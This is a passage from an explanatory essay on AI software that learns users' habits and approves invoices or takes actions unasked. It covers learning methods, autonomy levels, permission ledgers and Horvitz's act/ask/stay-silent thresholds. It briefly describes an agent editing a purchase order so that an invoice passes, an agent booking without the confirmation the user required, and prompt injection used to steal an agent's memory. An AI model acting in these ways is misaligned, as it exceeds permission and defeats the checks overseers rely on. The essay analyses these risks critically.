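# Software that learns a user's habits and acts unasked: automatic approvals, proactive suggestions and human oversight

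## What it means for software to act without being asked

Some software predicts what its users will want next and acts on the prediction without waiting for a request. A calendar program moves a meeting that clashes with a flight. A programming tool repairs a failing test before the programmer notices the failure. Software in accounts departments approves bills. Bill approval is the easiest case to examine because firms record every approval and each automatic one replaces a decision an employee would otherwise have made.

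A hypothetical firm receives 100,000 supplier invoices a year, about 400 every working day. One morning an invoice for £4,820 arrives from a supplier the firm has used for years. The purchase order, the firm's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price, gives £4,700. The firm's accounting software recognises the supplier, finds the order, compares the extra £120 with what the firm has paid this supplier before, and approves the invoice without any clerk having opened it.

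The software discussed here is embedded AI, which is built into a program people already use for work and has access to that program's records. (Engineers also use the term for AI that runs on small hardware devices, which is a different subject.) SAP's *What is embedded AI?* contrasts it with standalone tools that depend on exported data, and lists inheriting the host system's security and compliance rules as one of its advantages. SAP sells such software and presents this as a safeguard. Inheriting these rules does provide a safeguard, but a program that already holds the order book and the payment history also needs very little more before it can grant approvals.

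In an automatic approval, software lets a transaction or action proceed that a person would otherwise have had to approve. Whether this one was right depends on what the £120 was for. If the buyer agreed a delivery charge over the phone and never updated the order, the approval was correct. Stopping the invoice would have been a false hold, with the supplier waiting for its money while a clerk spent ten minutes finding out that nothing was wrong. If the supplier raised its price without telling anyone, the software made a false approval, letting through something it should have stopped. The invoice looks the same in both cases. If the firm sets the software to hold every invoice that differs from its order, it will make few false approvals of this sort but a great many false holds.

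"Proactive" is harder to define. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that researchers and companies apply the word to simple reminders and recommendation lists as readily as to systems that anticipate a goal and act on it. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". The approval of the £4,820 invoice meets this definition, provided the software itself worked out that the invoice was fit to approve.

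### From observing to learning

Such software works in a cycle. At the invented firm, it observes by reading the invoice and keeping a record of what clerks did with earlier ones. It predicts that a clerk would very probably approve this one, decides that the prediction is certain enough to act on, and approves the invoice. It then learns from whether a clerk reverses the approval the following week.

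Oh and colleagues write a version of this loop in three lines:

zₜ = R(cₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | zₜ, cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = U(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here cₜ is the context, meaning everything the software has on record at step t. The function R condenses it into a description of the present situation, zₜ. The policy π then picks an action aₜ based on cₜ and zₜ, and doing nothing counts as an action. U adds the action and any new observations, oₜ₊₁, to the record, which becomes the context for the next step. The software's later decisions therefore draw on its own earlier actions. If it treats its approval of £4,820 as a precedent, the next invoice at that price will look a little more normal than this one did, although no person has ever agreed to the price.

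The reaction is also patchy evidence, because the software gets one to only some of its decisions. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes this problem in assistants that offer help. The user's rejection shows the assistant that a suggestion was poor, but when the assistant stays silent it cannot observe whether the user needed help. With automatic approval, the missing feedback is on the cases where the software acts. A clerk has to review each invoice the software holds, but an approved invoice gets reviewed only if somebody complains, and a supplier who has been overpaid by £120 has little reason to complain.

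### Preparing, suggesting and executing

Intervention depth is how far the software goes on its own. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels: prepare, suggest and execute. The invented firm's software can handle the £4,820 invoice at any of these levels.

If the software only prepares, it collects the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's last dozen invoices and files them together. It shows nothing to anyone and changes nothing, but the papers are there when a clerk gets to the invoice. If it suggests, the clerk sees the invoice with a recommendation to approve it, a note that it is £120 over the order, and an approval button. If it executes, it approves the invoice without asking for confirmation, and the clerk may never see it.

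Preparing, suggesting and executing can all rest on the same prediction with the same confidence, but they differ in where a mistake surfaces. At the prepare depth, a wrong prediction wastes some computing time and perhaps leaves an irrelevant file. At the suggest depth, it takes up the clerk's attention. The clerk has a chance to catch it, though automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself) can make this less likely. At the execute depth, it immediately becomes a false approval. The software can also ask a question, such as whether the £120 is for delivery. Tang and colleagues treat asking as a separate mode and warn against placing it on a simple scale of autonomy, since a question reduces the software's uncertainty and adds to the user's work.

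A small experiment by Oh and colleagues suggests that people care about depth separately from whether the work is right. They showed 30 students and professionals the logs of an agent's dealings with a user over a simulated week. In one log, the user of a language-learning app tells the agent always to get confirmation before it books a review session. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a suitable session, with no clashes, and reports it afterwards. Across such logs, average trust on a five-point scale fell by 1.86 points after the agent switched from respecting the user's chosen depth to overstepping it, and rose by only 1.27 after it switched back. When the agent respected the chosen depth, overstepped it once and then respected it again, trust started at 4.43 and finished at 3.43. The participants were reading about somebody else's calendar, so I would not rely on the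 exact sizes. But the agent's bookings were correct throughout, so bad work cannot explain the fall.

Current models are not good at choosing the depth a user wants. In the same paper's simulated scenarios, Claude Opus 5 did best, matching the simulated user's preference 52.4% of the time. The other models scored between 39% and 51%. The main runs had step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers increased it for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its work improved and its trust scores levelled off.

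### A rule, a pattern and a goal

The software could have reached the same approval in three quite different ways, and product descriptions tend to run them together.

The finance manager may have written a rule to approve any invoice within 3% of its order. The £4,820 invoice is 2.6% over, so it passes. Tang and colleagues count a software decision as proactive only if it introduces something the user's instruction did not already settle, such as when to act or what to do, and only if staying silent was a real alternative. By that definition this approval is not proactive, and neither is a timer that goes off unprompted at a time the user set. The rule still produces automatic approvals, which need oversight. Anyone can read the rule, and a named person is responsible for it, but it keeps running after the reasons for it have changed. The manager may have chosen 3% when most orders were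 for a few hundred pounds. A supplier who works out the margin can bill 2.9% over on every order, and every invoice will comply.

Software may also act on a limit that nobody wrote. It finds in the firm's records that clerks nearly always approve this supplier's invoices when the excess is under about £150, so it starts approving them too. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes built agents that learned in this way, by watching a user handle e-mail and meetings. But learning from a habit can turn it into a policy that nobody chose. The clerks may have checked those invoices, or they may have approved them without checking at the end of the week. They might have objected if asked to adopt £150 as a standing limit.

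Tang and colleagues separate what the software guesses the user wants from what the user has permitted, and I think they are right to be strict about this. Their framework keeps permissions in a separate ledger, which only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a revocation can alter. Accepting a hundred suggestions therefore changes the software's estimate of the user's preferences but not its permissions. If permission is unknown, the software may ask for it but may not act. Even a large expected benefit can't make up for missing permission, because the framework removes forbidden actions before it compares the value of the rest. The drawback is that somebody has to give the permission and keep it up to date, which is part of the work the firm bought the software to avoid.

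Finally, the manager may have given an agent the goal of getting this month's invoices paid on time. An agent is software that plans and carries out its own steps towards an objective. It finds that the invoice, for £4,820, does not match the purchase order, for £4,700. It could write to the supplier or ask the buyer. It could also change the purchase order to £4,820, so that the invoice matches and goes through. The agent may well have permission to edit orders, and the manager did ask for prompt payment, but nobody agreed to this way of achieving it. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) separates systems that infer what a user might want next from agents that decide what to do and how to do it. It links agents to the risks of persisting with a goal, taking irreversible steps and pursuing objectives that differ from the user's.

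Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). These percentages are approximate because a model sorted the decisions by reading transcripts. One instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Even an agent that takes many steps is proactive only when it commits to something the user's request did not entail, as with the edited purchase order.

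An accounting system can combine a rule, a learned pattern and an agent. The rule sets the outer limit, the learned pattern determines what is approved within it, and the agent handles whatever is left over. Someone reviewing the £4,820 approval has to find out which of them produced it, because each has a different remedy: rewriting the rule, withdrawing the inferred permission, or restricting the steps the agent can take.

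### How much of the task the software takes over

Calling the invented firm's invoice handling "automated" hides a good deal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages and allow each its own degree of automation. The invoice might pass through them like this:

| Stage | At the invented firm | Who does it |
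| --- | --- | --- |
| Information acquisition | Read the supplier, amount and bank details off the invoice | Software |
| Information analysis | Find the order, work out the £120 difference, compare it with past invoices | Software |
| Decision and action selection | Approve, hold or ask | Software when confident, otherwise a clerk |
| Action implementation | Release the payment | A manager, in a weekly batch |

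This layout shows that the manager's weekly batch is the only remaining point at which a person could catch a false approval before the money leaves the firm. The manager may not look at all 2,000 lines before releasing them. The layout also shows that early errors carry through to later stages. If the software misreads £4,820 as £4,280 at the start, its analysis and decision can still be wrong even if it makes no further mistakes.

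The model's degrees of automation draw on a ten-level scale, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's work on the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries the option out if the person agrees. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to object. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The suggest depth covers levels 4 and 5. An approval that goes through at five o'clock unless a clerk objects is at level 6, but with only three depths available it counts as execute, even though the clerk had an afternoon to stop it.

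Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate, judging each choice first by its effect on the people involved: their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. How well it predicts behaviour is disputed. In a reply to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions differ from real-life observations. The table therefore describes the division of labour fairly but is a poor basis for predicting what the manager will do on a busy day.

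Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead classify autonomy by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The clerk who sees only the invoices that the software holds is an approver. If the software stopped holding invoices, she would become an observer, able to do little but watch. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the level of autonomy and that an agent's capability does not determine it, since even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. The invented firm, for example, could double its software's accuracy and keep the clerk as an approver.

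### Where this software works in late 2026

Automatic approval in the strict sense is found mainly in finance systems. In late 2025, the analyst firm ISG Research described agents that match purchase orders, draft journal entries and steer approvals within limits set by the customer. Vendors let the agents act on their own only in near-certain cases where an error would do limited harm, and otherwise had them propose actions. ISG found that actual use was fairly low. It expected vendors to try to automate whole processes during 2026, but thought scattered data would limit them to the simpler ones.

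Personal assistants handle calendars, messages, travel and shopping. Oh and colleagues note that open-source frameworks and capable free models now let people run such an agent on their own devices. Households that do this have no accounts department to notice a mistake. According to Zargham and colleagues, users typically want little initiative from such systems at first and accept more as they get used to them.

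Coding agents edit files and run commands, so users are usually asked to approve a command, and these requests can come many times an hour. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. The Decoder reports, citing an earlier Anthropic study, that new users of Anthropic's own agent had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

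## How the software learns a user's patterns

An accounting program can start learning from records the firm already keeps. For every past invoice, the invented firm has the supplier, the amount, the matching order, the account code (the label that assigns a cost to a category such as packaging or travel), the dates, the approver's name, and anything the approver changed before approving it.

To compare one invoice with another, the software turns these records into features, which are measurements it can work out for any invoice, old or new. For the £4,820 invoice they might look like this, with invented figures:

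| Record | Feature | The £4,820 invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount and order | Excess over the order | £120, or 2.6% |
| Supplier | Earlier invoices from this supplier | 60 |
| Account code | Same code as the supplier's last invoice? | Yes |
| Timing | Days since the supplier's last invoice | 31 |
| Approver | Clerk who usually handles this supplier | Same clerk for two years |
| Changes | Share of the supplier's invoices that a clerk corrected | 1 in 20 |

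The choice of features limits what the software can learn. An excess of £120 is the same in pounds on a £4,700 order as on a £300 order, but it is about 2.6% of the first and 40% of the second. The approver's name needs particular care because a new invoice doesn't have an approver yet. If the finance director sees only disputed bills, a model trained with the approver's name will be very accurate on old invoices but less accurate on new ones, where the name is missing. The software also can't learn from information that no field records, such as a phone call in which the buyer may have agreed to pay for delivery.

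The software learns to predict whether a clerk would approve an invoice unchanged, because the records include the clerk's decision on every past invoice. The finance manager would rather know whether the firm owes the money, but the records include that answer only for the few invoices that somebody later disputed or audited. As a result, the software also learns to predict the clerk's careless approvals.

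### Learning by watching

The simplest method stores past cases and looks up the ones most like the new case. Pattie Maes and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built e-mail and meeting agents that worked this way. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explains that, until then, either users had to write and update an agent's rules themselves, or engineers had to build in a great deal of knowledge that could not adapt to the individual. Maes and Kozierok wanted the agent to start with very little knowledge and learn the rest by watching the user.

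They say this works only if the job involves a lot of repetition and different users do it differently. Invoice handling is very repetitive, but clerks may well all do it the same way. If every clerk treats delivery charges alike, a written rule is enough.

The e-mail agent stores each message as a set of features (sender, recipients, subject keywords, whether the user has replied) together with what the user did with it. When a new message arrives, the agent computes its distance from every stored one:

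D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is the gap between the two messages on one feature, and each w is the weight of that feature. The agent calculates both from its records. Two senders count as close if the user tends to treat their messages the same way, and a feature gets a large weight if its value has correlated with a particular action in the past. At the invented firm, the supplier's name would carry a large weight if clerks routinely approve some suppliers and query others. The agent then takes the nearest few cases, five for example, and scores each action that occurs among them based on distance. It predicts the action with the highest score.

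It also computes a confidence for each prediction:

confidence = (1 − (dₚ/nₚ) ÷ (dₒ/nₒ)) × n/N

Here dₚ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and nₚ is how many of the close cases have that action. The terms dₒ and nₒ are the same quantities for all other actions. N is the number of cases the agent looks up, and n is how many of them fall within a maximum distance. The agent treats a negative result as zero.

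Suppose the five invoices nearest to the £4,820 one are all close enough to count. Clerks approved four of them, the closest at a distance of 0.2, and held one, at 0.6. The confidence in approval is (1 − 0.05/0.6) × 5/5, or 0.92. Now suppose the supplier is new and only two old invoices are close enough to count, an approved one at 0.5 and a held one at 0.6. Confidence drops to (1 − 0.5/0.6) × 2/5, or about 0.07. A shortage of precedents lowers the confidence by itself, which is a useful safeguard. The 0.92 measures how near the precedents are and how far they agree. It is not a probability, and only a check against later outcomes would show how often the agent is right at that level.

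The agent compares its confidence with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold it offers a suggestion, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acts without asking. The user sets both thresholds for each type of action and can set them higher for actions that are hard to reverse. With a do-it threshold of 0.95, the agent would suggest that the clerk approve the £4,820 invoice; at 0.90, it would approve the invoice itself. The agent also keeps a list of everything it has done on its own, which the user can view at any time.

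Besides watching the user, the agent learns from ignored suggestions. If the user does something else instead, it stores the correct action as a new example. The user can also train it on made-up cases by creating a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it into a folder. A finance manager could similarly create an invoice with only a supplier's name and mark it "hold".

Maes and Kozierok's agent adds a case to its memory only after the user has approved of the action, which reduces the risk that software will treat its own approvals as precedents. An automatic approval of £4,820 would not make the next one more likely until a person had confirmed it. The drawback is that the memory stops growing for the cases the firm has automated.

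The agent drops old examples once its memory is full, which lets it follow changes in the user's habits. But it would also forget rare events. If the memory holds six months of invoices, the annual insurance bill will look new to the agent every year.

Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. The agents eventually made mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning.

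Maes's 1994 article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" set out the approach more broadly. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on the article, organises the argument around competence (how the agent gets the knowledge it needs) and trust (how the user comes to feel comfortable delegating). Gradual learning is supposed to serve both, because the user gets used to the agent's decisions while the agent is still doing little. Stored examples also help, because the agent can justify a suggestion by pointing to a similar case and what the user did then, which a clerk can check in a minute.

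### Training a classifier on past decisions

A classifier does its learning in advance. A training program goes through, say, two years of clerks' decisions and adjusts a set of weights until the weighted features reproduce those decisions as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a common type, the estimated probability of approval is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where the x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. A large excess over the order would pull p down, and a long history with the supplier would push it up. If the sum in the inner brackets comes to 3 for the £4,820 invoice, p is 0.95.

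A team at Carnegie Mellon University instead used decision trees and neural networks in a calendar assistant that predicted the place, length and weekday of meetings. Maes and Kozierok thought their method could predict better, because training those models reduces individual cases to general rules and loses detail. They accepted that searching the memory takes more computing for each prediction.

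A classifier needs many examples of both decisions, such as approving and holding an invoice. If clerks held only 1,000 of last year's 100,000 invoices, a model that approves everything would be right 99% of the time but useless, because it would never identify an invoice to hold. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always choosing the most common decision.

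The model has no weight for a new supplier's name, so it relies on the amount, the code and the excess. If those look ordinary, it can return 0.95 for a company the firm has never dealt with. Unlike the nearest-neighbour calculation, the formula does not lower p for lack of precedent. The firm can add the number of earlier invoices as a feature, but this helps only if clerks were stricter with new suppliers. A new clerk causes less trouble if the model has learned from the whole department, because it applies the department's average habits to her until she has a record of her own.

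### Borrowing from similar users

Collaborative filtering uses other people's decisions to fill gaps in one person's record. The data form a grid with a row for each user, a column for each kind of request, and a yes or no wherever a user has decided. Most cells are empty, and the method predicts a user's missing answers from those of users who have agreed with them so far. MIT News described an early version from Maes's group, a music recommendation service called HOMR. New users filled in a survey, and the system looked for their "nearest neighbors" among everyone else. Current versions often learn a short list of numbers for each user and each kind of request, multiply the two lists item by item and add up the results, with a high total predicting a yes.

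This method needs more users than one accounts department has clerks, so it would suit a software vendor with thousands of customers. A column might stand for "regular supplier, up to 3% over the order, goods that need shipping". If firms similar to the invented one usually approve such invoices, the software predicts that this firm will too. The customers would have to agree to pool their decisions, though, and another firm's approval of similar invoices is no evidence that this buyer agreed to this £120.

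Pooling helps when a supplier is new to one firm but familiar to others. A supplier new to everybody has an empty column, so the method can't predict anything about it. A new user has an empty row, which is why HOMR began with a survey. Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994) tried another remedy in *Collaborative Interface Agents*, letting e-mail agents consult other users' agents. An agent working alone had to learn from scratch and could only take actions it had seen its own user take. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Maes recalled that the agents had all been learning the same things separately, such as that mailing lists matter less than personal mail.

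### Giving a language model the history

Software that uses a language model doesn't have to be trained on the firm's decisions. It can write out some of the history as text, add the new case, and ask the model for a decision and a confidence between 0 and 1. For the £4,820 invoice, the text might list two invoices from the same supplier that a clerk approved at £90 and £140 over, one that she held at £600 over, and her note on the £140 one, "delivery, fine". Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples affect the model's answer but don't change the model.

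The other methods would miss evidence like the clerk's note unless somebody had turned it into a feature. Someone still has to choose which of the supplier's 60 invoices go into the text, and the model's answer can depend on that choice. The text also includes the supplier's own words, so a line on the invoice such as "price change agreed with your finance team" may make approval more likely.

A language model can apply general knowledge to a new supplier, for instance that hauliers often add fuel surcharges. This lets it give a sensible-sounding answer without any precedent, but the answer may reflect what firms generally do rather than what the user's firm does. Similarly, when a user is new and there is no history to give the model, it predicts what a typical person of her description would do.

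### Predicting what a user would permit

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines collaborative filtering with a language model to predict whether a person would let an AI assistant share a given piece of data.

One study recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about requests such as passing a social security number to a tax program. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never". In five of the questions, the assistant asked for data that the task did not need.

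The prediction test used only the 7,563 "always" and "never" answers, which came from 181 people. The combined system gave OpenAI's o3-mini language model the user's earlier answers, age group, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy. It also gave the model the collaborative filter's predictions for the 35% of requests where those were reliable. The combined system performed worse when the researchers included all of the filter's predictions.

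| Method | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy when confident | Share of requests covered when confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model with the user's history | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The paper's abstract reports the 94.4% accuracy without mentioning that it applies to only about a quarter of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the combined system would decide 259, with about 15 mistakes, and leave the other 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would make about 149 mistakes. The system would usefully reduce the number of prompts, but it is far from able to handle all permissions by itself at 94% accuracy.

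Combining the collaborative filter with the language model added little accuracy over the language model alone. When each was limited to its confident predictions, the filter was more accurate and covered more cases, which suggests that its confidence scores predict correctness better than the language model's stated confidence. However, the filter alone cannot handle types of data it has never seen, and assistants keep encountering new ones.

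At full coverage, the combined system granted 15.2% of the requests that users wanted refused and refused 14.8% of those they wanted granted. For invoices, these errors are called false approvals and false holds.

With no history for a user, accuracy was 66.9%. Answers from one to four earlier queries raised it to 77.7%, and the full history of four to sixteen queries raised it to 85.1%. A program that granted every request would have scored 69.3%, more than the system without history, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers were "always". But that program would also have granted every request that users wanted refused, while the system without history granted 30.6% of them. A user's age, education and general attitudes therefore offer some protection, but the user's first few decisions are much more useful.

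There are two reasons to expect worse results in real use. First, the researchers tested the system only on cases where people had firm views. On average, participants answered "always" to 33.8% of requests and "never" to 10.7%, and the researchers left out the rest, which applied to one occasion only. Second, participants were responding to short descriptions of imagined situations, after being asked about privacy to make them more careful. They weren't actually sharing their social security numbers, and may decide differently when they are halfway through booking a real flight.

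*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera and colleagues, 2017), an older study, got closer to live behaviour by following 131 people as they used their own Android phones. The researchers used the results to build a classifier meant to grant or refuse apps' requests on the user's behalf and ask the user only when uncertain. Android's fixed list of permissions made this task easier.

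Accuracy also varied widely between people. The combined system was 97.6% accurate for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% accurate for the fifth it predicted worst. It was only 49% accurate for one participant, who shared freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse for social, financial and shopping ones. It was 59.1% accurate on payment details, and refused 87.5% of the requests for them that users would have allowed. Wu and colleagues found that people disagreed most about sensitive data of this kind, so the filter can learn little about one person's preferences from other people's choices.

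### What the history does not contain

The difficulty with new users and suppliers is called the cold-start problem, and it normally eases with time. Some preferences take much longer to appear in the record because no relevant case has come up yet. For example, the invented firm's finance manager may want to see every bill from companies connected to a director. Sixty approved invoices from ordinary suppliers don't show this preference, so the software will learn of it only when the first such bill goes through.

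Software could learn a user's preferences by asking about them. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current agents do this. It used 20 simulated users with 284 standing preferences in total, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, which the users revealed only when asked. An agent first helped each user with everyday tasks and could ask any question. Then the user went offline, and the agent had to do tasks that each depended on one of the preferences.

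Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents that received the relevant preference in advance succeeded 62 to 77 percentage points more often than agents working without it. Instructions encouraging agents to ask closed at most 15.5% of that gap. The gap is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers deliberately chose preferences that a sensible agent would get wrong by default. Still, the agents mostly applied preferences correctly once they had them, but failed to discover them. For now, the manager would do better to state her rule about directors than to wait for the agent to ask.

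### Watching the whole computer

Software can also fill the gaps by observing more. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes software that learns from anything a person does on a computer, using material such as screenshots. A model turns these observations into written statements about the user, assigns a confidence to each, and revises them as new evidence arrives. Other programs can then use the same statements, so the user does not have to start afresh with each program.

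This could settle the question of the £120. If the buyer confirmed the delivery charge by e-mail, the evidence is on his screen but not in the accounting records. None of the four learning methods would have found it, because they all work from the accounting program's data.

The same screenshots would also capture the buyer's bank balance, a letter from his doctor, and messages from colleagues who never agreed to be recorded. The written statements can be more sensitive than the pictures. A model could infer from a week of browsing that he "is probably looking for another job", even if no screen said so, and his employer might be able to read that. Collecting less reduces the exposure, but nobody can tell in advance which e-mail will explain which invoice. Storing everything on the buyer's own machine keeps it from the software company but protects it less from other programs he runs. Wu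 and colleagues point out that a malicious or compromised tool can steal what an agent has in its memory, for example by slipping instructions into text that the agent reads.

People's willingness to be observed depends heavily on the subject. In the same permission study, participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and 22.2% of financial ones. They were also less willing to share data the assistant did not need, which a system that watches the whole screen collects all day. When the assistant asked for such data, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%.

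## How the software decides whether to act, ask or stay silent

The logistic regression described above estimated a 0.95 chance that a clerk would approve the £4,820 invoice. Whether the software should approve it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A program that files e-mail can be wrong one time in twenty without much harm, but an accounts department would soon be in trouble if one in twenty of the invoices it paid was bad.

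In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz showed how software can weigh the harm of a mistake against the benefit of acting. His example was LookOut, a program that read messages in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked the user about it, or did nothing.

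### Horvitz's rule

Write A for acting and G for "the user wants this". There are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility u, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. If p is the probability of G given the evidence, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

and the expected utility of not acting is

p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the action threshold, above which acting is the better choice:

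p* = [u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)] / ([u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)] + [u(A, G) − u(not A, G)])

The bracket on top of the formula is the harm done by acting when the user doesn't want it, and the last bracket is the gain from acting when the user does. The threshold, p*, is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the gain. It is 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.9 when the harm is nine times the gain.

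At the invented firm, G means that the invoice is in order, A means approving it, and not acting means sending it to a clerk. Suppose a clerk's review takes ten minutes, costs £4 and catches every bad invoice, while a false approval costs £1,000. Approving a bad invoice then costs the firm £996 more than reviewing it, and approving a good one saves £4. So p* is 996/(996 + 4), or 0.996, and the software should send an invoice to the clerk if the probability that it is in order is 0.95.

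If the firm can recall a mistaken payment, so that a false approval costs only £40, the harm falls to £36 and p* to 0.90, and the software should approve. If the loss is £1,000 again but the clerk catches only one bad invoice in ten, sending her a bad invoice costs £904 on average (£4 for her time and a 90% chance of losing £1,000). Approving it therefore adds only £96 of harm, and p* is 0.96.

| Loss from a false approval | Bad invoices the clerk catches | p* | Expected cost of approving at 0.95 | Expected cost of review at 0.95 |
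| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1,000 | All | 0.996 | £50 | £4 |
| £40 | All | 0.90 | £2 | £4 |
| £1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.96 | £50 | £49 |

The prediction is the same in every row. The right threshold depends on how reversible the action is and on how good the human alternative is, and a firm can't read either of them off the software's accuracy. With these costs the calculation shortens to

1 − p* = cost of review / (share of bad invoices caught × loss)

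where the left side is the highest chance of error at which approval still makes sense.

A false approval costs £40 only if somebody notices it while the bank can still return the money. If people notice only half of the false approvals in time, the average loss is £520 and p* rises back to 0.992. Delaying the irreversible step also reduces the loss. The invented firm pays in a weekly batch, so anyone who spots a false approval before the batch goes out can cancel it for almost nothing.

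Software that is unsure can also do less than the full task. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it showed the user a whole week of the calendar, because Horvitz preferred a smaller, correct action to a larger one that the user might have to undo. The accounting software could likewise release the £4,700 that the firm agreed to pay and query only the £120.

The lower threshold for a careless clerk is correct but easy to misuse. Suppose 1,000 invoices each have a 3% chance of being bad. Approving them all loses £30,000. Sending them to the careless clerk costs £31,000, made up of £4,000 for her time and £27,000 for the 27 of 30 bad invoices she misses. The rule therefore favours approval, which saves £1,000. But a clerk who caught every bad invoice would save £26,000 compared with approving them all. Horvitz's rule picks the best of the options it is given, which don't include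 better reviewing.

### Asking as a third option

Horvitz treats asking the user a question as another action with its own utilities. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and asking before a wanted action is usually a little worse than going ahead. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle of the range. This gives two probability thresholds. The software stays silent below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

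Suppose the software can ask the buyer whether the £120 was for delivery, and answering costs £1 of his time. If he says yes, the software approves the invoice. If he says no, the invoice goes to the clerk, whose check costs another £4. If the software stays silent, the invoice stays in the clerk's queue, where she catches every bad one.

| | Cost if the invoice is in order | Cost if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
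| Approve | £0 | £1,000 |
| Ask the buyer | £1 | £5 |
| Leave it in the clerk's queue | £4 | £4 |

Asking is better than using the queue once p passes 0.25, but approving is better than asking only once p passes 995/996, or about 0.999. Without the option to ask, the threshold for approval was 0.996, so a cheap question replaces some automatic approvals as well as some of the clerk's work. The effect is larger if a false approval costs £40. The option to ask then raises the threshold for approval from 0.90 to 0.97, so at p = 0.95 the software should ask instead of approving.

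These results depend on the buyer answering correctly and on £1 covering the cost of interrupting him. If each question costs him £5 in lost concentration, the software should never ask. Horvitz expected the harm from an interruption to change during the day, and thought unwanted help would be more disruptive when the user was absorbed in something else. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or, as with Maes's agents, set the thresholds directly.

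### What the probability has to mean

The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. For example, 95% of the invoices scored at 0.95 should be in order. The invoice classifier's scores don't meet this standard because they predict whether clerks would approve an invoice, rather than whether it is in order.

When the threshold p* is close to 1, a small calibration error can reverse the decision. Suppose the software gives 60,000 of the year's invoices a score of 0.997, just above the threshold of 0.996, and approves them. If the score is right, 180 of them are bad and the firm loses £180,000, which is £60,000 less than reviewing them all would have cost. If only 98% are in order, 1,200 are bad and the firm loses £1.2 million. An overconfident model approves invoices that should have been reviewed, while an underconfident one sends good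 invoices to the clerk.

The difference between 99.7% and 98% is also hard to detect. If 2% of approved invoices are bad, a manager who checks 100 of them has about a 13% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Researchers use two main measures, and lower is better on both. To calculate expected calibration error, they sort predictions into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

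The software needs discrimination as well as calibration, which means it must give good invoices higher scores than bad ones. If 99% of invoices are in order, a program that scores every invoice at 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate good invoices from bad ones. At a threshold of 0.996 it sends every invoice to the clerk, and at 0.90 it approves them all.

### How far to trust a language model's stated confidence

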